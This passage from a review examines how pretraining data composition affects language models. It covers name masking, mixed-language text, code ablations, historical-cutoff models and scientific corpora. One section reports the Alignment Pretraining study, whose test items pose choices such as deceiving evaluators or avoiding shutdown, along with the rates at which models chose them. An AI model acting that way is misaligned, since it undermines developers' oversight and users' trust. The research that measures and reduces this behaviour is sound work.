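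They found a similar effect on gender bias. In documents that mentioned professions with a gender stereotype, they swapped "he" and "she" to go against the stereotype. The retrained models then relied less on stereotypes when identifying which of two people a pronoun referred to.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and replaced names throughout the corpus with placeholders such as PERSON184. A person kept the same placeholder within a document but not from one document to the next, so a model could follow a story without learning facts about anyone in it. They varied the share of detected names that they masked, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens:

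| Names masked | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with a supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% | 44.5% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 47.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 48.1% |

Recall fell sharply while the model got better at using a supplied text, so masking did not make it worse at everything. However, the last figure for recall probably overstates the effect. By default, Cohen and colleagues masked the names in the test questions too, and a question about where PERSON184 was born cannot be answered from memory. They also report 2.9% for questions with the names left in, but they discuss that test only for other tasks.

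### What co-occurrence does not explain

These experiments show that mentions of a name cause much of what a model learns about it, but they do not show that counting pairs of names is enough. After Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document in which the two names appeared together, accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than the model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17–44% of the documents in the batch, compared with 0.5–4.7% for documents containing both names.

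Some of the remaining accuracy may come from documents earlier in training, which the team did not alter. Models can retain what they have already learned. When Cohen and colleagues trained an ordinary model further on masked text, its recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The model may also combine documents, learning from one that a person worked at a certain museum and from another which city the museum is in.

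Nadkarni and colleagues used a better search method for multiple-choice science questions, which often contain no names to count. The method, BM25, is a standard way to rank documents by the words they share with a query. On one set of questions, replacing the top 1,000 documents for each question cut the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%, still well above the 25% baseline.

A low count therefore does not prove that a model lacks a fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts whose two names never appeared together in any matched text. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of related facts and to a preference for common answers, which are sometimes right by luck. A high count can also mislead. According to Zhang and colleagues (2024), also cited there, models tend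 to learn that two names go together rather than how they are related. Such a model might name Florence when asked where Dante died, although he died in Ravenna.

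## Controlled experiments: retraining with one part of the corpus changed

Researchers have also used retraining to test changes in a corpus's languages, wording, subject matter and time period. They keep the architecture, the training procedure and usually the number of tokens the same for the two models they compare, so a difference in scores comes either from the changed data or from chance.

Repeating each run with new random seeds would show how large the chance differences are, but few teams have the computing power to do it. One experiment on mixed-language text needed about 74,000 processor-hours for twelve models of only 1.35 billion parameters each. Larger models may also respond to data differently. Fixed-budget substitution matters little when researchers replace 2% of a corpus, but much more when they remove a large share, as in some experiments with program code and medical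 text.

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments inside one training run. Five repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five led to the same conclusions. In a new experiment, they replaced 0.09% of the training data with school mathematics problems. The model got better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any in its training data. They also tested for interactions between the experiments by briefly training existing models on the inserted data, and found only negligible effects.

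### Documents that mix languages

Web documents that contain more than one language include theses with two abstracts, dictionary pages and forum posts with foreign phrases. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed such documents from the training data to find out what they contribute. They paired English with French, German or Spanish and sampled 60 billion tokens in each language. For each pair, they trained one model on all the text and another without the mixed-language documents, which made up about 2% of the text.

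Translation collapsed. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one, fell by 56% on average. It fell in all six translation directions, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the team trained only one model per condition. Two further models for each pair, each with one kind of mixed-language document put back, show which documents mattered:

| Training corpus | Average BLEU |
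|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Only translated passages put back | 20.2 |
| Only documents that switch languages without translating put back | 12.4 |

Documents with translated passages were about 14% of the mixed-language documents, or roughly 0.3% of the corpus. Much of the model's ability to translate depended on them, which would have been hard to predict from their share of the corpus alone.

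The models failed partly because they often did not translate at all. When asked to translate English into German, the model trained without mixed-language documents produced German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on everything. Most of its other answers were in English. Its German answers were also worse, with a BLEU score of 7.7 against 17.4. They tended to keep the gist but lose detail, for example by translating "kids" as the German word for "family".

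Other abilities that cross languages barely changed. Accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5% on one set of questions about a text in another language and rose from 21.7% to 23.2% on a second set. Shao and colleagues also measured how often a model's internal representation of a sentence or word matched that of its translation. At a middle layer, removing the mixed-language documents lowered the match rate from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences, but from 68.7% to 55.1% for single words. Models seem to be able to learn to match whole sentences from separate texts in two languages, but seem to need translated text to match individual words. All four languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the result may differ for English and Chinese.

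### How much task data a skill needs

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by naming the country it has seen more often, by always choosing the first or last country in the question, or by comparing the areas. The corpus used in the study mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so choosing the more familiar name gives the wrong answer.

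In one experiment, researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens and varied the share of correctly answered comparisons in the text. At many points in training, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from frequency, position and true size. They then dropped each factor in turn to see how much worse its predictions became.

| Share of comparisons | Tokens | What best explained the model's answers, in order |
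|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | 110,000 | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | 1.1 million | Frequency, then position, then true size |
| 1% | 11 million | Frequency, then true size |

Across three random seeds, the models did not start to learn the task below some amount of relevant text. However, the added sentences had the same wording as the test, so 0.1% is not a threshold for ordinary prose.

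The early preference for frequent names came from the natural text. When Chan and colleagues selected passages so that every country appeared about equally often, the preference weakened and the models learned to compare sooner. This selection also changed the topics, with fewer passages about American politics and more about places such as Madagascar, so frequency was not quite the only difference.

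The same phases appeared in the same order in the OLMo 2 models, which were trained on natural text without these added sentences. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare countries correctly after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. In the first saved copy of the largest model, frequency best explained the answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. But nobody changed the training data of these large models, so the resemblance is not causal evidence at that scale, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

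### How the corpus states a fact

The wording of a fact can matter as well as its frequency. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, added two generalisations about made-up categories to TinyStories, a corpus of very simple stories. One was that "valins", a social group, are poor, and the other was that "pezzdens", a kind of object, are fast. They trained a 68-million-parameter model on each of several versions of the corpus. One version repeated the plain statement, and others gave individual examples, exceptions, or contexts that made the trait more or less likely. Another mixed all of these.

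A model that has learned such a generalisation flexibly should adjust it to context. Compared with airplanes in general, airplanes with strong engines are more likely to be fast, red airplanes are about as likely, and airplanes with broken engines are less likely. Mun and colleagues checked whether the probability a model gave to the trait changed in the right direction.

After plain repetition, the model kept the trait in 90% of tests with an irrelevant context, but raised the trait's probability in only 3% of tests with a strengthening context. After training on contexts, these figures were 35% and 62%. The mixture had the highest overall pass rate, 51%, compared with 47% for repetition and about 41% for exceptions. Guessing would give about 50% on most of these comparisons, so the overall rates are weak evidence, and the contrast between the individual tests is more informative.

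The link between wording and flexible use was weak in existing open models. Across 12 models from the Pythia and Olmo 3 families, no correlation with a type of wording exceeded about 0.2, and most were not statistically significant. The causal evidence comes from one tiny model design and two invented facts. If the finding holds more widely, counting how often a corpus pairs a group with a trait would not be enough to predict how rigidly a model applies the stereotype.

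### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text includes much discussion of AI, some of it about machines that deceive people or turn against them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more inclined to behave badly. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For one, they removed documents flagged by a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For two others, they kept everything and added about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

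Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. One was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends at the expense of its developers or users, for example by deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks.

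| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing the existing discussion. Adding bad examples raised the rate by six points on the article questions and had no effect on the others. The evidence that ordinary web text about AI does harm therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the experiment cannot show that hostile portrayals caused the harm.

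Tice and colleagues then finetuned all four models in the same way, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples had done worse than the unfiltered model before finetuning, but now did better. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. If so, a base model's training data would not reliably predict how its finetuned version compares with others.

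When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, the rate after finetuning was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% when they were present throughout. The late addition used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

There are good reasons not to treat 9% as a measure of how safely the model would act. For each article question, the team generated about 2,800 documents that described a similar situation and explained the good choice, which is close to training on the test itself. The textbook questions only partly avoid this problem, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The models had also trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Choosing between two described actions is far easier than behaving well throughout a long task with real tools, and models of this size cannot carry out such tasks.

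The finetuning was also a weak test of persistence, because it did not include reinforcement learning and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception by the model. The added documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow finetuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs with other random seeds, and their error bars show only the variation across eight versions of the prompt.

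The paper describes the loss in other abilities as small. The average score across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were present throughout training, but accuracy fell by 11 points each on two of them, a set of easy science questions and a test of everyday physical reasoning.

### Exchanging the whole corpus

Replacing an entire corpus can change which skills a model is good at. Vaira and colleagues compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with BabyLM 2026, the mixture rich in dialogue and speech to children. One test asked models to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Another, called entity tracking, asked them to follow objects through a series of moves between boxes, with a chance score of 20%. The main models had 58 million parameters and learned partly by imitating larger models trained on the same corpus, a method called distillation.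 In the first of two runs, they scored as follows:

| Corpus | Words | Grammar | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britannica | 10 million | 64.7% | 37.1% |
| BabyLM 2026 | 10 million | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Britannica | 37 million | 66.0% | 21.8% |
| BabyLM 2026 | 37 million | 76.3% | 17.1% |

Across all model types and both seeds, training on BabyLM gave the higher grammar score in all 20 comparisons, and training on Britannica gave the higher entity-tracking score in 18 of 20. The grammar result is solid, but the size of the entity-tracking gap is uncertain. Without distillation, Britannica led by three points at 10 million words in the first run, but BabyLM led by more than six in the second. Training on more Britannica text also lowered the entity-tracking score almost to chance.

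The encyclopedia did not give the models a clear advantage in world knowledge. Both groups scored about 50% on a test with two options per question, the score expected from guessing. Vaira and colleagues suggest that the encyclopedia's long passages about one subject resemble the entity-tracking test more closely than BabyLM's documents do. Its articles average 1,089 words, against 8.6 for a BabyLM document, and its sentences are almost three times as long. Swapping whole corpora changes all these properties at once, so the experiment cannot show which one made the difference.

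### Models with a historical cutoff

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens, almost all from books. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026). That paper introduces smaller models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918.

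These models are worse at predicting text about later events. Levine and colleagues gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Its loss in bits per byte rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while the loss of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed roughly flat. Kocur compared words from the period with later words in matched sentences. His largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, but two modern Polish models did not show this gap.

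Knowledge of earlier events is patchier. Luo and colleagues asked several models about events from 1700 to 2025 and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some further information. For events before its cutoff, the finetuned Talkie answered 34.5% correctly, and the best version of TypewriterLM answered 6.2% correctly. Without finetuning, the scores were 2.9% and 0.9%. Finetuning probably helped mainly by teaching the models to answer questions, so a base model's failure to answer does not prove that the fact is missing from its corpus.

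No model answered more than 0.1% of questions about events after the cutoff correctly, or 0.9% if the year did not have to be right. This is only weak evidence that the corpus contains no later text, because the models also fail on most events before the cutoff. Some answers show that later text did leak in. An earlier version of Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

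Text from after the cutoff gets in through unreliable dates and modern additions to old books, such as introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that the catalogue dated by the first year of its series. Kocur checked 3,978 documents against a library database and found 13 scans from collections of modern, in-copyright editions. The date field had flagged none of them. He estimates that, after filtering, later text from one of the Polish corpus's two sources still makes up 0.04–0.38% of the whole corpus. A model's training data therefore only approximately matches the cutoff its developers intended.

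The historical models' training text also differs from that of modern models in quality as well as date. Almost all of it comes from scanned paper, and scanning software misreads many letters. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, training on conventional machine transcriptions was 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

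Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie to separate some of these effects. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, but was trained on recent web text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on core language and number tasks, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They attribute the rest to transcription errors and a different mix of subjects, but have not measured the two separately.

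Unfamiliarity with modern English also accounts for part of what looks like weaker reasoning in a historical model. Luo and colleagues took everyday-reasoning questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in the style of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Training a model on text from before a single cutoff does not guarantee that it can write in the style of a given period. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that Talkie is only modestly good at imitating a particular decade and tends to sound too modern for the nineteenth century, probably because more of its training text comes from later years.

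Finetuning can introduce modern influences into a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues finetuned Talkie on question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a modern Claude model grade its answers. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in the finetuning data almost entirely to words from the historical source passages. Comparing Ranke-4B models with different cutoffs would keep more of these factors constant than comparing any of them with a model trained on today's web.

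## Code corpora: ablation experiments and their conflicting results

Developers include program code even when training models not meant mainly for programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining mixture for Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta, and 17% for Llama 3, released a year later. One reason for including code is a common belief that it teaches a model to reason in general. Experiments testing this have had conflicting results, partly because they differ in what data they use in place of the code.

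### What a code corpus contains

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes The Stack v2, a large public corpus from BigCode, an open research project led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Most of the corpus comes from GitHub repositories, which hold projects' files and the history of changes to them. It also contains issues, in which users report and discuss faults; pull requests, which propose changes and collect reviewers' comments; notebooks, which alternate code with explanations; and documentation. Some other code corpora add question-and-answer pages from sites such as Stack Exchange.

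The team started from a September 2023 snapshot of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and took the latest version of each repository's main branch. They kept files with a permissive licence or none, and dropped commercial code and code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Filters removed files with more than 100,000 lines, auto-generated files, and files with too few letters or long stretches of encoded data. Fifteen volunteers inspected samples from about 1,000 file types and rejected 130 of them. For issues, the team deleted comments by bots and favoured conversations between at least two people.

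These choices reduced the data in 32 popular languages from 6,457 gigabytes after deduplication to 1,923 in the version used to train the largest StarCoder2 model. HTML fell from 37% of the total to 5%. Markdown, which people mostly use to write documentation, was then the largest language at almost 13%, so much of a code corpus is ordinary prose.

The full training set of The Stack v2 has about 900 billion tokens, while that of The Stack v3 has around 4.9 trillion, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. The raw files grew from 67.5 terabytes in v2 to 113.7 in v3. Hugging Face removed near-copies from the training version of v3, applied further quality filters and stored each repository as one unit, so that a model can process related files together.

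### Evidence that code improves reasoning

The belief arose partly from comparisons of existing models. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, recount that Fu and Khot speculated in 2022 that code explained some of the improvement between two generations of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Ma and colleagues later found that a model trained on text and code did better at logical, legal and scientific reasoning than one trained on text alone. But the first model was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the second on about 26.5 billion, so the extra training could account for some of the gain.

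Aryabumi and colleagues kept the number of tokens constant, training six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The share of code ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest was ordinary text. On 11 tests of reasoning in natural language, the model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% higher in relative terms than the model with none (a score of 40% would become 41.4%). Reasoning scores held up until the share of code reached 75%, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one with none. The estimate from published models, 15–25% code, is similar.

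World knowledge scores, by contrast, were 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. Apart from the large gain in programming, a developer who cares equally about both kinds of test would have little reason to choose 25% code over none.

The order of training made a larger difference. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, but about 14% lower on world knowledge. Adding a final stage of 40 billion tokens raised reasoning by 3.6% when 20% of the stage was code, but brought no gain when it contained no code.

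Aryabumi and colleagues also tested what kind of code mattered. They started with a model trained only on code from GitHub and replaced part of its data:

| Replacement | Language reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% markup, such as HTML and Markdown | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| 15% issues, notebooks and Stack Exchange threads | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| 10% synthetic programming problems with verified solutions | +9.0% | +44.9% |

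The first two replacements contain much more prose than ordinary program files. The baseline model had seen almost no other prose, so any prose might have helped it. These gains therefore do not show that text about code is better than text about other subjects.

### Adding code without removing language

Petty and colleagues tried to separate the effect of code from the effect of losing text. They used models with 374 million parameters, web text from a corpus called C4, and code from GitHub, and trained each mixture with five random seeds. In their "competitive" design, every model had 132 billion training tokens, and code displaced up to 90% of the text. In the "additive" design, every model had 132 billion tokens of text, with code on top. If code makes up a share m of the final mixture, the total is

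total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m)

The total is 165 billion tokens at 20% code and 264 billion at 50%. Because those models train for longer, the team also trained models on equally large amounts of text alone.

| Task | Code displaces text | Code added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences into logical formulas | Improves | Improves |
| Arithmetic with several digits | Improves up to 40–50% code, then tends to decline | Improves modestly |
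| Turning active sentences into passive ones | Worsens | Worsens, and falls below text-only training of equal length |
| Four tests of word parts, implied meaning, general knowledge and reasoning about fantasy stories | Worsens | Worsens |

The gain on logical formulas was largest for sentences with unfamiliar structures, where the fitted trend rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the competitive design and by 16.5 in the additive one. The share of answers with balanced brackets barely changed, so the models seem to have become better at putting the right words in the right places in the formula rather than at balancing brackets.

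The additive results are harder to explain, because those models had seen as much language as the baseline and some of their language skills still declined. Petty and colleagues suggest that a falling proportion of text weakens what a model learns about language, even if the amount of text stays constant. They did not test this separately.

On a broad set of multiple-choice tasks that did not involve programming, more code in the competitive design made the effects more varied (p = 0.0002) and improved the best quarter of task trends (p = 0.006). The change in the average was not statistically significant. These results support a claim about particular tasks better than a claim about reasoning in general.

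### Separating programs from text about programs

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies did not separate standalone code from code mixed with natural language. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains. The "Code" domain contains standalone functions and programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. The "Code-NL" domain contains code that alternates with natural language, such as a worked physics problem with a short calculation in Python. They compared models trained with and without the Code domain, keeping Code-NL in both.

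The model with pure code was much better at programming, as expected, but scored 14.38% lower on average in mathematics. The difference was small on two sets of school-level problems (+0.4% and −3%). On harder sets, the model scored 22.64% lower on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench. These percentages appear to be relative changes, which can look very large when the models solve only a tenth of the problems on a test.

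The experiment removed code but kept the total number of tokens constant, so the other domains, including mathematics, expanded in proportion. If a corpus has 20% code and 10% mathematics, for example, removing the code raises mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more than before. The model without code then trains on more mathematics as well as less code, so its advantage does not prove that code interferes with mathematics. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as fixed-budget substitution effects and acknowledge that code takes space from mathematical data. Replacing the code with web text alone would have better separated the effect of removing code from the effect of adding mathematics.

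The models probably trained on only a sample of the 10-trillion-token corpus. According to the training details, training ran for 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences in each, so covering the whole corpus would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four smaller models, which gave weaker and less consistent results. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and two are conventional:

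| Model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without code | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The models without code did better every time on MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems, but worse every time on OlympiadBench, the opposite of the main result. Leaving code out raised the average score across all the mathematics benchmarks listed for each model by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. The evidence that pure code does not improve mathematics performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does serious damage.

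A further experiment tested whether code helps because of structure it shares with some mathematical writing. The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from web text, then used it to select mathematical documents that looked like code. The selected documents had more indentation and explicit intermediate steps. When these documents replaced other mathematical documents, keeping the total amount of mathematics constant, the average mathematics score rose by 17.56% and programming scores fell by only about 1%. School-level problems were an exception, with losses of 6.29% and 2%.

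No domain grew or shrank in this comparison, so it avoids the main weakness of the code ablation. But the selected documents were also longer, averaging 2,821 units of text, compared with 531 in the MATH collection that the researchers used as a reference. Length or thoroughness, rather than code-like structure, may explain part of the gain.

*MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of language models with fewer than a billion parameters, reports a different result. Its developers removed one data source at a time and measured the change in loss on sets of code, mathematics and general knowledge. StarCoder's code data reduced loss on mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, reduced loss on code. Because the experiment measured loss rather than accuracy, this result does not directly contradict the lower test scores that Zhao and colleagues found.

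### Common sense across nine mixtures

The evidence agrees better on physical common sense. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures and correlated the share of code with accuracy. For the larger model, the correlation was −0.77 on PIQA, which asks questions such as which household object would serve a given purpose. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it was −0.94 for one model size and −0.80 for the other, though the paper is inconsistent about which was which.

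The correlations were positive for some tests of other kinds of common sense. For the larger model, they were +0.51 for questions about social situations, +0.24 for general common-sense questions and +0.35 for yes-or-no questions about world knowledge. With nine data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The losses on the physical tests pass this threshold, but the gains do not and could easily be due to chance.

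The design also cannot isolate code. The nine mixtures combine three sources of web text with three sets of proportions:

| Web text | Code | Curated sources, such as Wikipedia and academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 25% | 45% | 30% |

For each percentage point of code added, the mixture loses two points of web text and gains one point of curated text. A drop in physical common sense could therefore come from the loss of web pages, which describe everyday events far more often than programs or encyclopedias do. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since code also displaced web text in their experiments. Including code lowered PIQA by 2.11% and HellaSwag by 2.39% in their main comparison, and all four smaller models also did worse on HellaSwag with code than without it.

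The effects changed with model size. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Fan and colleagues found a correlation with code of +0.12 for the smaller model and −0.68 for the larger. Most experiments on code use models of roughly these sizes, so the recommended proportions of code may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

### Which features of code matter

Another approach is to keep the amount of code constant and damage it in different ways. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this in 3,331 finetuning experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected programming tasks, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write solutions in ten programming languages, and built a dataset of 120,000 examples. Some versions of the dataset changed the code's structure, for example by removing all spaces or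 turning it into a flowchart. Others changed its meaning for a reader by renaming variables, replacing keywords with nonsense or shuffling comments.

Changes to structure did more harm, especially in mathematics and programming. Exact syntax mattered less. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real programs, while a numbered list of the same steps in plain prose generally did worse. Even absurd or misleading comments often did little damage. Differences between programming languages were mostly small, although Java and Rust tended to be better for mathematics and Python for natural-language tasks.

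Layout and explicit steps also distinguished the mathematical documents that helped Zhao and colleagues' models. But the weak effect of comments seems to conflict with their view that mixtures of code and explanation produce the gains in reasoning. This may be because every example in the finetuning data began with a task in ordinary language, which explained the program's purpose even when the code had no comments.

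These experiments are weaker evidence on whether a corpus should contain code at all, because the models had already been pretrained, probably on large amounts of code, and Waheed and colleagues changed only the finetuning data. They compared four conditions: no finetuning, code, natural language, and an equal mixture of the two. Code or the mixture performed best on 64% of natural-language tasks, compared with the 50% expected if the winner were picked at random.

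Training on code may also make models more likely to produce structured output. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two small Spanish security models. The smaller one, trained on about 65% code and technical text, produced correctly formatted commands for external tools in six out of six checks. The larger one, trained mainly on web text, produced none until further finetuning taught it the format. However, the models also differed in size and training schedule. The code-heavy model also issued commands when it should have answered in words, so it seems to have learned a habit of using the format rather than better judgement about when to use it.

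The planned share of code and technical text in the smaller model's training data was 23%. Other sources were too small to supply their planned shares for the whole run, and code filled much of the gap. The actual share was almost three times the planned one, so anyone estimating the effect of composition from the planned mixture would have used the wrong figure.

### Why the experiments disagree

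The studies differ in what they call code and in what they remove to make room for it.

| Study | What counts as code | What gives way to it | Main result outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues | GitHub code, with markup and related text in some runs | General text | Language reasoning best at 25%; knowledge falls |
| Petty and colleagues, competitive | GitHub code with its comments | Web text | Arithmetic and formal output improve; some language tasks worsen |
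| Petty and colleagues, additive | The same | Nothing | Similar gains and losses |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programs without comments or explanations | All other domains, including mathematics | Mathematics falls by 14.38% |
| Fan and colleagues | StarCoder data or The Stack v2 | Web text, while curated text also grows | Physical common sense falls |

The studies conflict over reasoning largely because they define it differently. Aryabumi and colleagues tested reasoning about ordinary language, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main result concerns difficult mathematics. The rest of the corpus probably matters too. Petty and colleagues mixed code with general web text, which contains relatively little formal, step-by-step material. Zhao and colleagues' corpus already had separate domains for mathematics and for code with explanations, so pure code added less and displaced data that was more valuable.

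These differences do not explain why some language skills declined even when Petty and colleagues removed no text, or why the effect on OlympiadBench scores reversed between the main and smaller models in Zhao and colleagues' study. None of the studies removed programs and explanatory code separately, replacing each with the same web text. Such an experiment would show how much of the benefit comes from each kind of data.

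The share of code in a corpus is thus a good sign of a model's programming ability but a poor guide to its reasoning. Two corpora with 20% code could have very different effects on reasoning if one contained bare program files and the other contained notebooks and discussions.

### Errors in the source code

Public repositories contain bugs, insecure patterns and calls to outdated library functions. A model learns to reproduce these roughly as often as they occur, as it does with wrong dates in a corpus. If 900 files call a library function by its old name and 100 by its new one, the model is more likely to write the old name, even if it has learned that the new one exists.

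The newer call can become more probable if a file listing the project's library versions appears before the program. The Stack v2 keeps plain-text files with "requirement" in their names, which often contain such lists. Storing whole repositories together, as in The Stack v3, makes it easier for a model to learn from this kind of evidence.

Filtering addresses only some of these errors. Taking the latest version of a repository leaves out bugs that its developers have already fixed, but the latest version of an abandoned project may be many years old. Lozhkov and colleagues list basic filters that look for generated files, encoded data and odd formatting, but do not run the programs. Zhao and colleagues also reject invalid syntax, but a program with valid syntax can still have a security flaw. BigCode removed malicious code from The Stack v2, while *Fresh Data for Coding Models* warns that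 the newer corpus may still include some.

The benchmarks in these ablations are poorly suited to measuring errors inherited from training code. HumanEval, for example, checks whether a short function returns the right results. A function can pass while handling passwords unsafely or calling a library function that the next version will remove. A higher score after adding code to the training data therefore does not show that the model writes safer or more current programs.

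The verified synthetic problems provide some indirect evidence that cleaner code helps. They made up only 10% of the data in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment, yet programming scores rose by 44.9%. However, both the problems and the benchmarks were Python exercises, so the gain may come from practice on similar tasks as much as from the absence of bugs. Testing the effect of correctness would require two sets of programs with the same tasks and style, one with working solutions and one with typical mistakes.

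## Scientific and mathematical corpora: how much to add and when

A corpus of chemistry or mathematical proofs may hold only a few hundred million tokens, while a pretraining run uses hundreds of billions or more. Developers who want a model to learn such a field must decide what share of the training data the corpus should make up, how often to repeat it and when to add it. These decisions interact, so a share that helps in a short run can do harm in a longer one, which repeats the same text more often.

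### Galactica, Minerva and DeepSeekMath

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could be trained with almost no general web text. Meta's training corpus of 106 billion tokens was 83% scientific papers, about 7% code, about 7% reference works and only 1% web pages. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, went through the corpus about 4.25 times. Its held-out loss fell over the first four passes, but at the start of the fifth it began to overfit, improving on the training text while getting worse on new text.

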